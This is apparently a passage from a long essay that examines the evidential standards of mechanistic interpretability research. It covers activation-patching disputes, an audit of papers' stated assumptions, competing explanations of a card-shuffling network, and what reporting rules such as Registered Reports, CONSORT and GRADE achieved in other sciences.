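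Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a tiny network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units:

| Hidden unit | Value when the input is x | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Only unit 3 contributes to the output. Unit 1 holds the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but always holds zero.

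On input 1, the units hold 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher wants to know where the network stores its input. They run the network on input 5, where the units hold 5, 0 and 5, and patch activations from that run into the run on input 1. Patching unit 3 gives 1, 0 and 5, which changes the output to 5, and the researcher correctly concludes that unit 3 stores the input.

The researcher could instead patch the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally, which makes their sum match its value in the other run and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum rises from 1 to 5, so each unit goes up by 2, and the three units now hold 3, 2 and 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5.

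Both patches score perfectly on the metric, which is whether the output changed from 1 to 5. But the assumption that a patch works through a route the network itself uses is false for the second patch. That patch took information from a unit that normally has no effect on the output and used it to switch on a unit that the network never uses. Repeating the experiment on a thousand inputs would not reveal this problem, because the scores would still be perfect.

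Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small, on the task of picking the right name to finish a sentence. They let an optimiser search one MLP layer for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Patching this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer slightly *increased* the preference, by 8%, and it is odd for part of a layer to matter so much more than all of it. They then removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, and the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, which they had other reasons to trust, lost much less in the same test, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

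Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they rejected the word "illusion" and called these cases simple facts about how networks represent things. They also showed that unit 3 itself can fail the test. Removing the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output and patching what remains raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

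That calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction, which is shorter than the original and which Wu, Geiger and colleagues did not rescale. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the original paper's patching formula requires, the output reaches 5 and unit 3 passes. But the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2 then passes too, so the test can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. They argued that in a real model the same trick would have to mix activations from separate components.

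The two teams also disagreed about the metric. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which the critics read as a failure to find anything. The original team had already argued that several components often share a job, and that three as strong as this one would together change the answer. The dispute seems to have ended well, since Lin and Liu's reference list names Geiger as a co-author of the 2024 conference version.

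### An audit of ten papers

If assumptions like this one usually go unstated, the first step of the argument is in trouble. In May 2026 Lin and Liu reported an audit of ten interpretability papers, which they had coded on four questions:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 by implication, none with a stated basis |
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all |
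| Does it include a test that could prove them false? | None in full, 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does it offer a validation metric in place of the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

Two of the ten papers, the one by Bricken and colleagues and its 2024 successor on Claude 3 Sonnet, came from the Transformer Circuits Thread. Both got the worst code on each of the last three questions, and only one conference paper did as badly. The two papers that separated metrics from assumptions, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were both critiques of other people's methods.

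Lin and Liu argue that this is why researchers keep getting surprised. For example, Leask and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes learn different features. This result matters only if someone had assumed they would learn the same ones.

In an extension to 30 papers, two coders again found that none had a dedicated section. They found that 19 or 26 of the papers used a metric in place of assumptions, depending on how one resolves the coders' disagreements.

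#### How far to trust it

The count of zero out of 30 provides almost no evidence, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract can't contain a section. All 30 papers could have had one and the count would probably still have been zero. Lin and Liu admit that the coders read only abstracts, but still call the zero count the robust finding. For the same reason, the extension couldn't detect evidence grades, margin notes or lists of unexplained results, which are nearly always in the body of a paper.

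The zero-out-of-ten result is better evidence because it came from searching the main text. But only one person coded the papers, and Lin and Liu say they chose them to support a position. The ten don't include the induction-heads paper, which has a graded table, and the two Thread papers come from a period when Anthropic had mostly stopped grading. So the audit doesn't compare papers that use the conventions with papers that don't.

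Lin and Liu also get some details wrong. They write that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but the model was a one-layer transformer. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads to find the names circuit, which has 26 heads. They also criticize Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in a paper that appeared a year later.

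More seriously, at least two of the codes look too harsh:

- **Wang and colleagues** got "No" for a test that could prove their assumptions false. Yet the first assumption that Lin and Liu want them to test is that the circuit is complete, and they did test it, with a search that the circuit failed.
- **Bricken and colleagues** got "no explicit statement" of assumptions. Lin and Liu's main complaint about SAE papers is the unstated assumption that the features are the model's true units. Bricken and colleagues had openly left that question undecided. "In part" would be fairer.

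With these two corrections, the number of papers that don't discuss their assumptions would fall from four to three, and the number with no test would fall from seven to six. That still isn't a good record, and none of the ten papers collected its assumptions in one place. However, a section for assumptions is also only a reporting convention. A paper can discuss an assumption properly without one, or include one and fill it with platitudes.

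The audit's two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report a kappa of 0.26, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that two coders answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 42% of the time. When another coder went through the same papers, agreement with the settled answers on this question was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.08.

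According to Lin and Liu, the coders disagreed about whether informal talk of limitations, which fills circuits-style papers, counts as disclosing an assumption. If two people with the same instructions can't agree on whether a caveat states an assumption, ordinary readers probably can't either, and the first step of the argument is weaker than the number of caveats suggests. Lin and Liu conclude much the same, but the coders read only abstracts, and the full papers may be clearer.

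The audit also hints that authors become more careful after someone shows them a specific mistake. Under the stricter count, all six SAE papers offered a metric in place of assumptions, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to work on illusions and failure modes in activation patching. However, seven papers are very few, and some of them may be the critiques themselves, so the pattern may not be real.

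### Small claims and striking pictures

The second step, that researchers test the claims they can see, fails when a claim is too big or too vague to test. In 2020, Olah and colleagues argued that because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, researchers should make claims about tiny parts of one. If the part is small enough, researchers can reason about its behaviour mathematically. Each claim then covers very little, but Olah and colleagues hoped that people could eventually break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits, which would act as a kind of foundation.

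They also defended making qualitative observations before measuring, using the discovery of cells as an example of a qualitative result that mattered enormously. Microscopes, they wrote, seem to have languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that work in this style cherry-picks its results. A network contains a huge number of possible circuits, and Casper argued that Olah and colleagues had picked a few and proposed an explanation for each, without accounting for how many they had looked at. Casper thought the explanations were great hypotheses with too little evidence behind them, and pointed out that neurons drawn at random from a public collection look much less clear than the ones in the papers. Casper also worried that a field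 that judges its methods by their best examples will end up with methods that work well in the best case, when safety depends on the average or worst case.

The statistical point is sound, because a search through many neurons can turn up convincing examples by chance. If one in a thousand neurons with no real meaning looks convincing, a search of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 will find about ten of them, which is enough examples for an essay.

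Some claims in *Zoom In* are much better supported than others. Casper agreed that the later work on curve detectors was thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, but objected that detecting curves is a very simple task. The seven arguments about curves would be unlikely to all hold by chance. The car circuit had no comparable evidence, and Cammarata has now withdrawn the original interpretation of it.

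Olah and Jermyn gave a fuller defence of qualitative research in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argued that researchers in mature sciences can rely on summary numbers because they know which few hypotheses they are choosing between. In a young field, researchers first need to look at rich data to learn what the hypotheses are. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics.

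Olah and Jermyn were scathing about papers that define a metric, claim it represents some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. The weak point is usually whether the metric tracks the property, and error bars don't help with that. Their example was their own failed SAE penalty, which improved both standard scores but made the features harder to interpret. Lin and Liu make a similar complaint, but they want a formal list of assumptions, while Olah and Jermyn want people to spend more time looking at the data.

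To tell whether a qualitative result is real, Olah and Jermyn mainly look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so elaborate that it can't be noise or a product of the instrument. The cells Hooke saw through his microscope are one example, and the weights between curve detectors are another. They say such a result holds up even if it was cherry-picked, since it wouldn't matter if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects first.

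That is a good reply to Casper about whether something exists, but a poor one about what it does or how common it is, and most of the disputed claims are about its function or prevalence. Hooke's drawing, for example, proves that cork has cells, but not that the cell is the basic unit of living things.

The condition that the pattern can't come from the instrument is also hard to check. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image a network used but often reproduce the outlines of the image. Anthropic's crosscoder note is a more awkward example. Its three clean groups of features were also striking, but in an open model they turned out to be largely a product of the training penalty. Even careful readers would have needed to work through the loss function to see where the pattern came from. Olah and Jermyn do warn that it is "exceedingly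 easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

### One small network, three explanations

It can be hard to settle what even a small network does. One example is a network with a single hidden layer that takes two shuffles of five cards and outputs the one shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. There are 120 shuffles, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs, and a trained network gets practically all of them right.

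Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and picks the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. Mathematicians have long known that this method works.

Later the same year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up exactly and reached a different conclusion. In this account, the neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that put a particular card in the fifth position. A typical neuron fires when the combined shuffle is definitely not in a certain class. With five cards and five positions, there are 25 facts of the form "this card isn't in that position", and together they identify the answer.

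Their criticism shows how a numbered list can help a sceptic. They restated the evidence for the matrix account as four numbered points and answered each one. They argued that some of the evidence fitted the coset account equally well. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each "matrix" is 1 or −1.

They also tested their own account by changing the network. A neuron normally outputs zero when its total input is negative, which discards information that the coset method could use. When they made neurons output the absolute value of the total instead, the average loss fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement. In their acknowledgements, they thank Nanda, whose paper they were criticising, for telling them not to hold back for fear of giving offence.

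Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Every network they examined had both properties. Neither team had explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed an explanation, and both properties follow from it.

They tested each explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 questions. To do this, the program has to take shortcuts that are valid only if the network works as the explanation says. If the network departs too far from the explanation, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero.

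The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any of the 100 networks the team trained. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to check every question. It gave no guarantee for about half, and in many of those the team could find where the network differed from the explanation.

A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset account, because someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues said their translation might have been too pessimistic. Their most important result for other researchers probably came from repeating Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset account can't be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so passing these interventions was only weak support for an explanation, even though they could have exposed a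 bad one.

The case fits the second and third steps well. Within 20 months, two teams had tested a published claim and its rival, and the accepted answer had changed twice. The case gives less support to the hope that small claims are safe. Although the network was small enough for exact mathematics and all three teams were competent, the first two explanations still left out much of what the network was doing. Its small size did allow others to discover this.

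The case does not support the fourth step. The first two papers appeared at ICML in the ordinary conference format. They were easy to check because the task had an exact definition and anyone could train the same network quickly, not because of margin notes or printed comments.

### Passing three tests and failing a fourth

People can also conclude too much from a test. An evidence grade such as "Strong, Causal" means that somebody intervened on the model, but different interventions test different claims.

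Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined what evidence is needed to assign a role to an attention head. Researchers usually have up to three kinds: removing the head hurts performance on the task, its activations contain readable information about the task, and restoring them repairs the damage. Quirke added a fourth test, which copies the head's activations into a prompt that asks for a different task. If the head carries the instruction "add", for example, this should make the model add when the prompt asks for subtraction.

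One case concerned questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model:

- Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other type of question.
- Restoring the most important head while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage.
- Copying that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209.

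In the control, activations from another prompt that asked for the *same* computation raised the addition answer by 1.338, slightly more than in the third result. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, and copying it disturbed several answers at once. Without the control, most people would have taken the third result as success and reported that the head carries the instruction to add.

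Quirke fully tested about 8 of the 15 possible combinations of three models and five question types, and found no clean transfer of a computation in any of them. The abstract gives most of the finding's limits. In a small network trained for the purpose, the method detected a transferable state in only one of three training runs. Other components might carry the instruction, and the older transfer results lack proper error estimates. Still, the study clearly shows that a head can pass the three usual tests without having the role people would assign to it.

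*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with an invented example. Suppose a translation model learns from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one neuron causes it to choose masculine words. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case the model is translating correctly. Researchers couldn't tell which by switching the neuron on and off with text of that kind, and would need a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor.

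Evidence grades could have included the result of each intervention. "Removing it hurts, restoring it helps, moving it fails" takes little more room than "Medium, Causal", and readers would know which experiment to ask for next.

### Would the tests have come anyway?

The fourth step is the hardest to support, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without Distill. The best evidence for it is the crosscoder note, which included both the loss function and an early sign of the faults that Minder and colleagues later found.

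Most of the other important corrections don't seem to depend on the conventions. Makelov and colleagues criticised a method that other researchers had published in ordinary papers. Yin and Steinhardt needed open models of several sizes and a clear definition of an induction head. Leask and colleagues needed SAEs they could train themselves. In each case, easy access to models probably mattered more than the writing conventions.

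Nobody appears to have fairly compared papers that use many of the conventions with papers that use few. A fair comparison would take papers from the same years on similar questions and count how often outsiders tested the main claim and how often it held up. It would also have to adjust for Anthropic's fame, since its papers attract more attention than most, whatever their format.

On the present evidence, the conventions changed what authors told readers much more than the standard of evidence they held themselves to. The clearest exceptions are cases where someone imposed a harder test, as the neuroscientist did by pressing Olah and colleagues about tuning curves.

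### New rules for 2026

Several researchers have concluded that voluntary frankness isn't enough. Lin and Liu want a fixed procedure borrowed from economics. Authors would say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They would number their assumptions in the main text. They would test each important assumption, show how the conclusions depend on it, or say what finding would count against it. They would also explain what happens to the conclusions if an assumption fails.

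For activation patching, one item on the list would be that the patch doesn't activate a pathway the model never otherwise uses. Authors who had to write that down would have a decent chance of thinking of the problem that Makelov and colleagues found. But the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, and authors could avoid it by writing "is associated with" and letting readers infer causation. Lin and Liu also recognise that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for it.

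*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public website for continuous reviewing. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments, partial results and comments on single claims, and could revise them at any time. The site would record which claims depend on which others. If an assumption turned out to be false, everyone following a claim that relied on it would get a warning, which would have been useful to readers of the crosscoder note.

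They argue that useful criticism already exists but gets lost in forum threads and chat servers. For example, a researcher reported that a different test of the names circuit had recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but did so in a forum comment that someone who reads only the paper will never see.

They open with the dispute over the card-shuffling network and wrongly describe the first two papers as impossible to compare because of inconsistent methods. Both teams used the same task and network design, and Stander and colleagues compared the two accounts point by point. The difficulty was that each side's evidence was compatible with more than one explanation. A website would have helped people find the dispute, but someone still had to invent the stricter test that led to progress.

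Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that formal standards would stifle a young field by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and always open to revision. They also acknowledge that researchers currently get little credit for checking other people's work, and suggest that reviewers could build a public record, as programmers do with shared code. They admit that the plan depends on active users, which they don't yet have. A website also wouldn't by itself make anyone test results they don't want to use.

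Several of these calls for reform come from overlapping teams. Quirke is also an author of the website proposal. Fazl Barez is an author of that proposal, of the paper by Lee and colleagues, and of the review that complained about cherry-picking. These researchers may be right, but their papers don't show that the whole field wants new rules. Lin and Liu's proposal appears to come from outside that group. It is also the easiest to try, because a single conference could add it to its submission checklist and compare the papers from before and after.

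## What reporting rules did in other sciences

A conference that adopted Lin and Liu's rule about causal claims would be following other fields that tell authors what to disclose. Medicine, psychology and computational linguistics already have rules much like the interpretability conventions, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. Without a controlled study of the conventions themselves, this evidence is probably the best guide available.

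A reporting rule's effect is especially likely to depend on whether anyone enforces it and whether it applies before researchers know their results, when it can still change the research. A rule that applies only afterwards can change little except the write-up.

| Rule | Closest interpretability convention | Voluntary or enforced | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports, in psychology and other fields | Listed claims | Authors choose the format, then the journal holds them to their plan | Before data collection |
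| CONSORT, for clinical trials | Admitted gaps and failures | Many journals endorse it, but enforcement varies | Mostly after the results |
| Limitations sections and the NeurIPS checklist | Sections on limitations and open questions | Enforced | After the results |
| GRADE, in medicine | Evidence grades | Organisations choose to adopt it | After the results |
| Stated uncertainty in public statistics | Hedges | Voluntary | After the results |

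Evidence on the effects of reporting rules is limited. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (Dudda, Kormann et al., 2025) found 105 studies of attempts to make research more reproducible. Only 15 tested whether results became easier to reproduce. The other 90 measured outcomes that were more convenient to measure, such as whether researchers shared their data. Only five of the 105 were randomised experiments.

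### Hypotheses reviewed in advance

Authors who want to publish a Registered Report send a journal their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers criticise the plan. If the editor accepts it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed plan. They can still add exploratory analyses at the end. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

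In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel and colleagues compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some Registered Reports repeat earlier studies, perhaps because somebody doubted them, but the paper's preprint gives a figure of only 50% for those that weren't direct replications.

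Researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may choose it for their riskier ideas, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists writing ordinary papers predict their results correctly 96% of the time. Many must be leaving out failures, or changing the analysis or the hypothesis until the results fit.

The most useful comparison for listed claims is O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, which matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers. Among the 381 papers that had hypotheses, O'Mahony could clearly identify an average of 69% of a Registered Report's hypotheses and 68% of an ordinary paper's. But the results fully supported only 25% of the hypotheses in the median Registered Report, compared with 67% in the median ordinary paper.

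The two kinds of paper were about equally clear about what they had set out to test, so clearer claims can't explain why their findings were so different. O'Mahony suggests that ordinary papers may do well on clarity because some authors write the hypothesis after seeing the results, when it is easy to be precise. The Registered Report format may help a little, since 18% of Registered Reports had no identifiable hypothesis, compared with 29% of ordinary papers.

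Committing to a plan doesn't always have this effect. In ordinary preregistration, no journal reviews the plan or promises to publish the outcome. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The share of positive results was 69% in the first group and 68% in the second. (The resemblance to O'Mahony's figures is a coincidence.) The researchers had to count results differently in the two groups, which may have hidden a real difference.

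The preregistered studies did show signs of better research. Of these, 55% used a calculation to decide how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of the others, and their median sample was 216 people instead of 116. But careful researchers may simply be more likely to preregister.

Two studies from other fields suggest that preregistration does most good when somebody else examines the plan and holds the researchers to it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that in sports science, preregistration made a negligible difference to how often results supported the hypotheses, and that more than two-thirds of the preregistered studies contained a hypothesis that wasn't in the plan. *Study preregistration* describes a parapsychology registry that reviews every plan thoroughly and posts it irreversibly. Results supported 16% of the hypotheses registered there, compared with 46.6%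 in unregistered work. These comparisons differ in too many ways to show whether outside review caused the difference.

A field with good theories should often be right, so fewer positive results don't necessarily mean better research. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes more direct evidence from a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and found them no less novel or creative.

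### Required disclosure

CONSORT is a checklist and flow diagram for reporting randomised clinical trials, first published in 1996. One item covers how the researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would get, because a doctor who knew might steer sicker patients away from that treatment.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarised 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, and five of the differences were statistically significant. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. If 30 of every 100 trials in other journals did so, about 54 of every 100 would in endorsing journals.

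None of the evaluations was randomised, and better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT. Three of the review's five authors disclosed that they had led the development of CONSORT. Endorsement is also a weak form of enforcement. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* counts more than 600 endorsing journals, but reports that endorsement is typically just a statement in the instructions to authors.

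A randomised experiment on ARRIVE, a similar checklist for reporting research on live animals, was more discouraging. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two halves. For one half, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page where they had addressed each item.

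The journal accepted 340 papers from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, and none reported every item. Only one of the 38 items improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which appeared in 52.1% of control papers and 74.1% of checklist papers. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and manuscripts still went to peer review if their authors ignored two requests for the checklist. Hair and colleagues contrast this with ten *Nature* journals that made a checklist compulsory at the first revision. Reporting in those journals then improved significantly compared with other journals.

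If a conference asked authors for a section on causal assumptions, it would probably get a result similar to *PLOS ONE*'s, unless reviewers checked those sections.

A study can also be well reported and badly done. When authors fill in the ARRIVE checklist at submission, the experiment is already over. A trial whose authors admit that they didn't conceal allocation complies with CONSORT on that item but is still a bad trial. *Do acupuncture trials have lower risk of bias*, a study of 4,715 trials, separates poor reporting from poor conduct. It rated allocation concealment as too unclear to judge in 63% of the trials and at high risk of bias in another 20%. Over five decades, the share at high risk didn't fall significantly on any of the measures.

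Medicine as a whole may have done better. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* reports that trial quality improved between 1966 and 2018. But medical editors also pushed for compulsory trial registration during that time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to CONSORT. A researcher who knows from the start that a journal will ask about allocation concealment may well plan for it, which would improve the research itself, but these studies don't measure how often that happens.

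### Limitations sections on demand

Two leading conferences on language processing require a limitations section, EMNLP since 2022 and ACL since 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the requirement. Enforcing it raised the share to 97.8% at the 2022 EMNLP and 100% at the 2025 EMNLP.

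The team used a language model to sort the remarks into types, and people checked any new types it proposed. Limits of scope appeared in about 30% of the sections in 2020 and more than 65% in 2025. Typically, the authors had tested one model and the findings may not apply to larger ones. Mentions of constraints in the method itself became less common after 2021. Authors were increasingly admitting the kind of limitation that does their work the least harm. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the requirement may not be the reason, because large language models spread through the field at about the same time and gave everyone new limits of scope to mention.

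Limitations sections were short, with a median of about 140 words in recent years, but they covered more kinds of limitation than before. Authors also tended to soften limitations with remarks about future work or strong results. When a limitation wasn't followed by another limitation, a remark about future work came next 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% expected by chance. Claims of strong results also came just before a limitation more often than expected by chance (17.5% against 11.8%). These differences are modest, and sentence order can't prove what an author intended. But 90 papers in 2025 had a limitations section with no explicit limitation, and some of these sections contained only plans for future work.

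Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra read 60 papers for *LimGen* (2024) and found the same habit of presenting future plans as limitations in many of them. But in more than half of the papers, the stated limitation was hard to work out from the rest of the text. This is a good argument for requiring a limitations section, since many readers would otherwise have missed the problem.

NeurIPS uses a checklist instead. According to the instructions reprinted in *FormCoach* (2025), the organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist without reviewing it. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" to each question and add a sentence or two of justification, which the conference publishes with the paper. The questions include whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope, and whether the paper discusses its limitations. In the 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness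 of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), the organisers promise to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

An author can comply with a reporting rule without disclosing much. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) answers "No" to the limitations question, on the grounds that the work is too early for its limitations to be known, and points to five open questions instead.

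None of these studies tested whether papers' claims held up better after the conferences required the sections, and Thaeprasit and colleagues write that their data capture "what is said rather than what is true".

### Grades with rules behind them

GRADE, the most widely used system for grading medical evidence, has four levels, from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the grade for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or imprecise estimates, and must give a reason each time. They can raise the grade of observational evidence if, for example, the effect is very large. More than 65 organisations have adopted the system, according to *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*.

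With rules like these, a reader who disagrees with a grade can point to the step they dispute, which was impossible with the undefined "Medium" and "Strong" in the induction-heads table. The rules don't guarantee that raters agree, though. In an early pilot study, *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, 17 people received instructions and independently graded the evidence on 12 medical questions. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0, no better than chance, to 0.82, which is very good.

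Two raters can agree on most outcomes and still have a kappa of 0. If each calls 90% of outcomes "high", they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an actual agreement rate of 82% gives a kappa of 0. Even so, a reader who sees a single grade can't tell whether another rater would have given the same one.

GRADE is also meant for a whole body of evidence, usually other people's studies, whereas Olsson and colleagues graded their own arguments. It is applied after the research is done, so it can improve research only indirectly, when somebody responds to a low grade by running a better trial. Lan and colleagues cite GRADE as a precedent for standards in interpretability, but they warn that a study that passes a checklist can give "a false sense of rigor".

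### Whether readers respond to hedges

Any authors who leave out uncertainty for fear of losing readers' trust seem to be overestimating the risk. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed COVID-19 statistics to 10,519 people, either as a single number or with a range. The range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it had no effect on their trust in the source.

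People don't seem to respond to stated uncertainty very differently when the subject is contested. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, which expressed uncertainty in words or as a range. People's prior beliefs about subjects such as immigration affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

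If hedging doesn't lower readers' confidence, that is reassuring for authors but less so for readers, because a hedge on a weak claim should make people less confident in it. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, 2014) tested this on 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one abstract that favoured a treatment, and half of them saw a version with a short section on the limitations of the evidence. Average confidence in the results, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 4.4 with the section and 4.6 without it. The margin of error makes a true drop of more than about 0.7 points unlikely.

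The clinicians may have already allowed for the usual problems, since their confidence was below 5 with or without the added sections. Those sections were also only about 27 words long. Still, the caveats hardly affected these readers, who resemble researchers reading each other's papers more closely than the general public does.

### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability researchers mostly apply the conventions voluntarily, to their own work, and after they know the results. In all three respects, the conventions differ from Registered Reports, the rule with the best evidence of improving research, and are closer to a checklist that nobody verifies. Some teams have received outside criticism before publication, as when Brian Wandell pressed Olah and colleagues about tuning curves, but that depended on personal contacts.

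Informal notes, like Registered Reports, give researchers a place to report failed experiments. But a journal commits to publishing a Registered Report before anyone knows the results, while a team writing informal notes can still choose which failures to mention.

The comparison has serious limits. A clinical trial usually compares two treatments on an outcome chosen in advance. Researchers studying a network often don't know what to ask until they have looked inside it, and nobody could have written a useful plan for discovering curve detectors. Experiments on networks also take much less time and money. A sceptic can often download the model and repeat the work in a day or so, but can't easily repeat a trial of a thousand patients, so reviewing a plan in advance is more useful in medicine. But when experiments are this easy to run, researchers can run a hundred and report only the best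 one, which is the problem a plan prevents.

A sensible compromise would be to review only the test that follows exploration. The team studying head 3.7 could look at as many passages of code as it liked. Before switching the head off in the final test, it would predict in writing how many more brackets the model would leave unclosed, and show the prediction to a sceptical colleague. The colleague might ask the team to switch off a few random heads for comparison. This would probably add a couple of days to the project, whereas a journal's review of the same plan could take months.
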